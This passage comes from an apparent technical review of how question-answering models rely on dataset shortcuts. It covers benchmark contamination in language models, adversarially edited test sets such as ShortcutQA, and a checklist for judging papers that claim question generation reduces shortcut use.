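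They also trained that standard model with a penalty for answering correctly when the image was a random one. With the penalty weight that gave the best overall test score, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.4% on the test set but fell from 64.7% to 54.2% on held-out questions resembling the training data. Researchers usually measure ordinary accuracy by retraining on a more balanced dataset, which hid most of this loss because accuracy there fell only from 59.9% to 57.2%. Developers should therefore choose λ and the stopping point on ordinary validation data, then score the same trained model on both test sets.

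Developers should also test artifacts that the method didn't target. Mikula and colleagues tried three methods for reducing reliance on a chosen shortcut, and on average each one slightly increased reliance on other shortcuts. For HotpotQA, a developer could use both the altered passages and test questions split by the answer's position.

### Old test sets and current language models

The datasets behind most of these tests have been public for years, so a current language model may have seen them in training. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched large collections of web text for benchmark items and counted an item as present if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred somewhere in the collection. It found 40.1% of a SQuAD sample in DCLM-baseline, a collection for training language models, but only 2.8% in the Pile, an older collection. For SQuAD it searched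 for passages, which come from Wikipedia, so the questions and answers may not have been in either collection.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes giving four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 80% of GSM8K's test problems with their answers. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, the four models recited only 1.9% to 3.3%. The method counts only exact matches, so the models may remember more, but large-scale recitation doesn't seem to be the main problem for reading comprehension.

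General knowledge may be a bigger confound. When Fang and colleagues removed the passages, GPT-4o still gave the exact answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA and 27% in MuSiQue. They consider this evidence of leaked test data, but a model can know facts from Wikipedia without having seen the question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found an even stronger effect on yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. Language models that weren't given the supporting evidence kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance and showed no sign of having memorised the test.

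If a model has memorized an answer, these tests can understate or overstate its reliance on artifacts. AddSent leaves the right answer unchanged, so the model can answer from memory despite the distractor and look robust. If a test changes the facts in the passage, the same model may give the old answer and appear to have used a shortcut. If removing the evidence doesn't change the model's answer, the reason may also be memorization rather than a shortcut.

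New questions help, but a model may still be able to answer a recent one from older training data. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) discusses a recently published claim about Barron Trump and the Senate, which a model can refute from his birth year, 2006, and the minimum age for senators, 30. *RECON* (2026) describes a filter that removes a question if at least two of three language models answer it correctly without its context. The model under test should be one of the three, because it may be able to answer questions that the others can't. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) proposes automatically generating new multi-hop questions whenever the old ones become unreliable. Using invented facts, as Yun and colleagues do, is the most direct way to prevent a model from relying on prior knowledge, though it can make the questions harder for other reasons.

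### ShortcutQA and newer shortcut tests

Language models can also write the test passages. To build ShortcutQA, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, had GPT-4 edit passages from SQuAD and NewsQA without changing the right answers. The method combines five kinds of edit:

1. GPT-4 writes a distractor sentence that answers a slightly different question.
2. It makes longer versions of the distractor.
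3. A program tries each version at the beginning and end of the passage.
4. GPT-4 adds words between the right answer and the nearest word that also occurs in the question.
5. It rewrites the text around the answer to share fewer words with the question.

When an example had several edited versions, the method kept the one that misled GPT-3.5 most. Levy and colleagues checked 600 edited examples by hand and kept 490.

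| Model | SQuAD F1, original → edited | NewsQA F1, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 → 44.0 | 47.0 → 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 87.4 → 69.8 | 65.6 → 54.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 91.5 → 76.7 | 56.8 → 50.5 |

GPT-4 lost 17.6 points on SQuAD passages that it had edited itself. In a control, GPT-4 extended the passages and rephrased the answer sentences without targeting any shortcut, and its score fell by 8.2 points to 79.2. Nearly half of the loss could therefore come from the editing alone. The other 9.4 points may partly reflect the choice of versions that misled GPT-3.5, a step the control left out. The dataset of edited passages also applies several edits to each passage, so a low score doesn't show which shortcut a model relied on. It is useful as a second test alongside AddSent, but its original passages are just as old as AddSent's.

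A test whose distractors only repeat the question's words could miss other weaknesses that current models may have. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), every model lost the most accuracy when the distractors had the same format as the right record, even though their names were quite different from the one in that record. With nearly identical names, the two strongest models recovered most of their accuracy.

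The best recent evidence that language models still use shortcuts comes from test items that none of them can have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 sentence pairs from text published after 1 September 2026. Some followed MultiNLI's writing instructions, which tend to produce telltale words such as "not" in contradictions, and others avoided the best-known cues. When nouns were removed, eight language models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the other pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not", the seven models tested did better on the other pairs. Memorisation can't explain this reversal. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as sentence length, and usually only one volunteer checked each pair, so the percentages are less reliable than the reversal.

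### A checklist for reading a claim

This checklist is for a paper that claims question generation reduces shortcut use. The controls in rows 5 and 6 matter most for that claim, but few of the experiments described here include them.

| Question about the paper | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the researchers score the same trained model on ordinary questions and on ones where the shortcut fails? | The gain may be general accuracy, or come at its expense |
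| 2. Did the score where the shortcut fails rise, and the drop shrink? | See models B and C above |
| 3. Does the model become less sure when its supporting text is missing but the answer is still there? | It may not use the evidence |
| 4. Is the question clearly more probable given the right evidence than given a similar distractor? | The generator may be copying words, ignoring the text or receiving a leak |
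| 5. Did another extra loss, or a mismatched question, help less? | Any extra training might do |
| 6. Did the baseline have the same labels, pretrained encoder and training time? | One of these may explain the gain |
| 7. Did tuning use only ordinary validation data? | The method may be fitted to the test |
| 8. Is the reduction in the drop large compared with the variation between training runs? | It may be chance |
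| 9. Did reliance fall for an artifact that the method didn't target? | The model may have changed shortcuts |
| 10. Does the model fail most test questions without the passages? | It may be answering from memory |
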